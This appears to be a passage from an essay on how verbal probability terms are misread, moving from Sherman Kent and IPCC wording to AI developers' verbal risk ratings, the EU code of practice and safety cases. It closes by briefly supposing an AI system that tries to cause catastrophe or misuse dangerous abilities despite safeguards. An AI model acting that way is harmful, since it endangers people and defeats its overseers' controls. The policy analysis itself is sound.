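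The best-known evidence on how people read such words comes from Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst. In 1951, his office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 percent, and was disturbed to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

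Publishing a definition helps only partly. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported a study of people in 24 countries who read sentences from the United Nations climate panel, which gives each of its probability terms a numerical range. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. They came closer to the official ranges when the sentences included the numbers next to the terms. Numbers can still be misunderstood, as Lina Khan's optimistic 15 percent was, but her listeners knew what probability she had given.

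AI developers also describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's published assessments described the risk from its models as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. Without numerical definitions, the change could mean that the risk had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 1 to 2 percent, or that the company had become more cautious in its wording. Outsiders can't use the change in a break-even calculation or later check whether "low" was right.

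Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate how probable and how severe the harm from their models could be, but they don't have to use numbers. They can give a verbal score, a matrix that combines a word for likelihood with a word for severity, or numerical ranges. They also agree to define levels of risk by what a model can do. A rule based on abilities is easier to enforce than one based on a disputed probability, because people can test abilities. But whoever decides which ability should trigger which safeguard has to consider how likely the ability is to lead to harm.

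Some developers also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear reactors in Britain have long had to prepare them. The burden of proof is on the developer, which is the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose for estimates of catastrophe. A safety case can include probabilities but doesn't have to.

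The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Like Goodin's argument for disarmament, this relies on a disaster being impossible, so it needs no estimate of how probable one is. It is convincing for a weak system but fails once tests show that a system has dangerous abilities. The developer then has to argue that the system is unlikely to misuse those abilities, or that the safeguards would probably stop it. A regulator who accepts either argument has accepted a judgement of probability, even if no one has written down a number.
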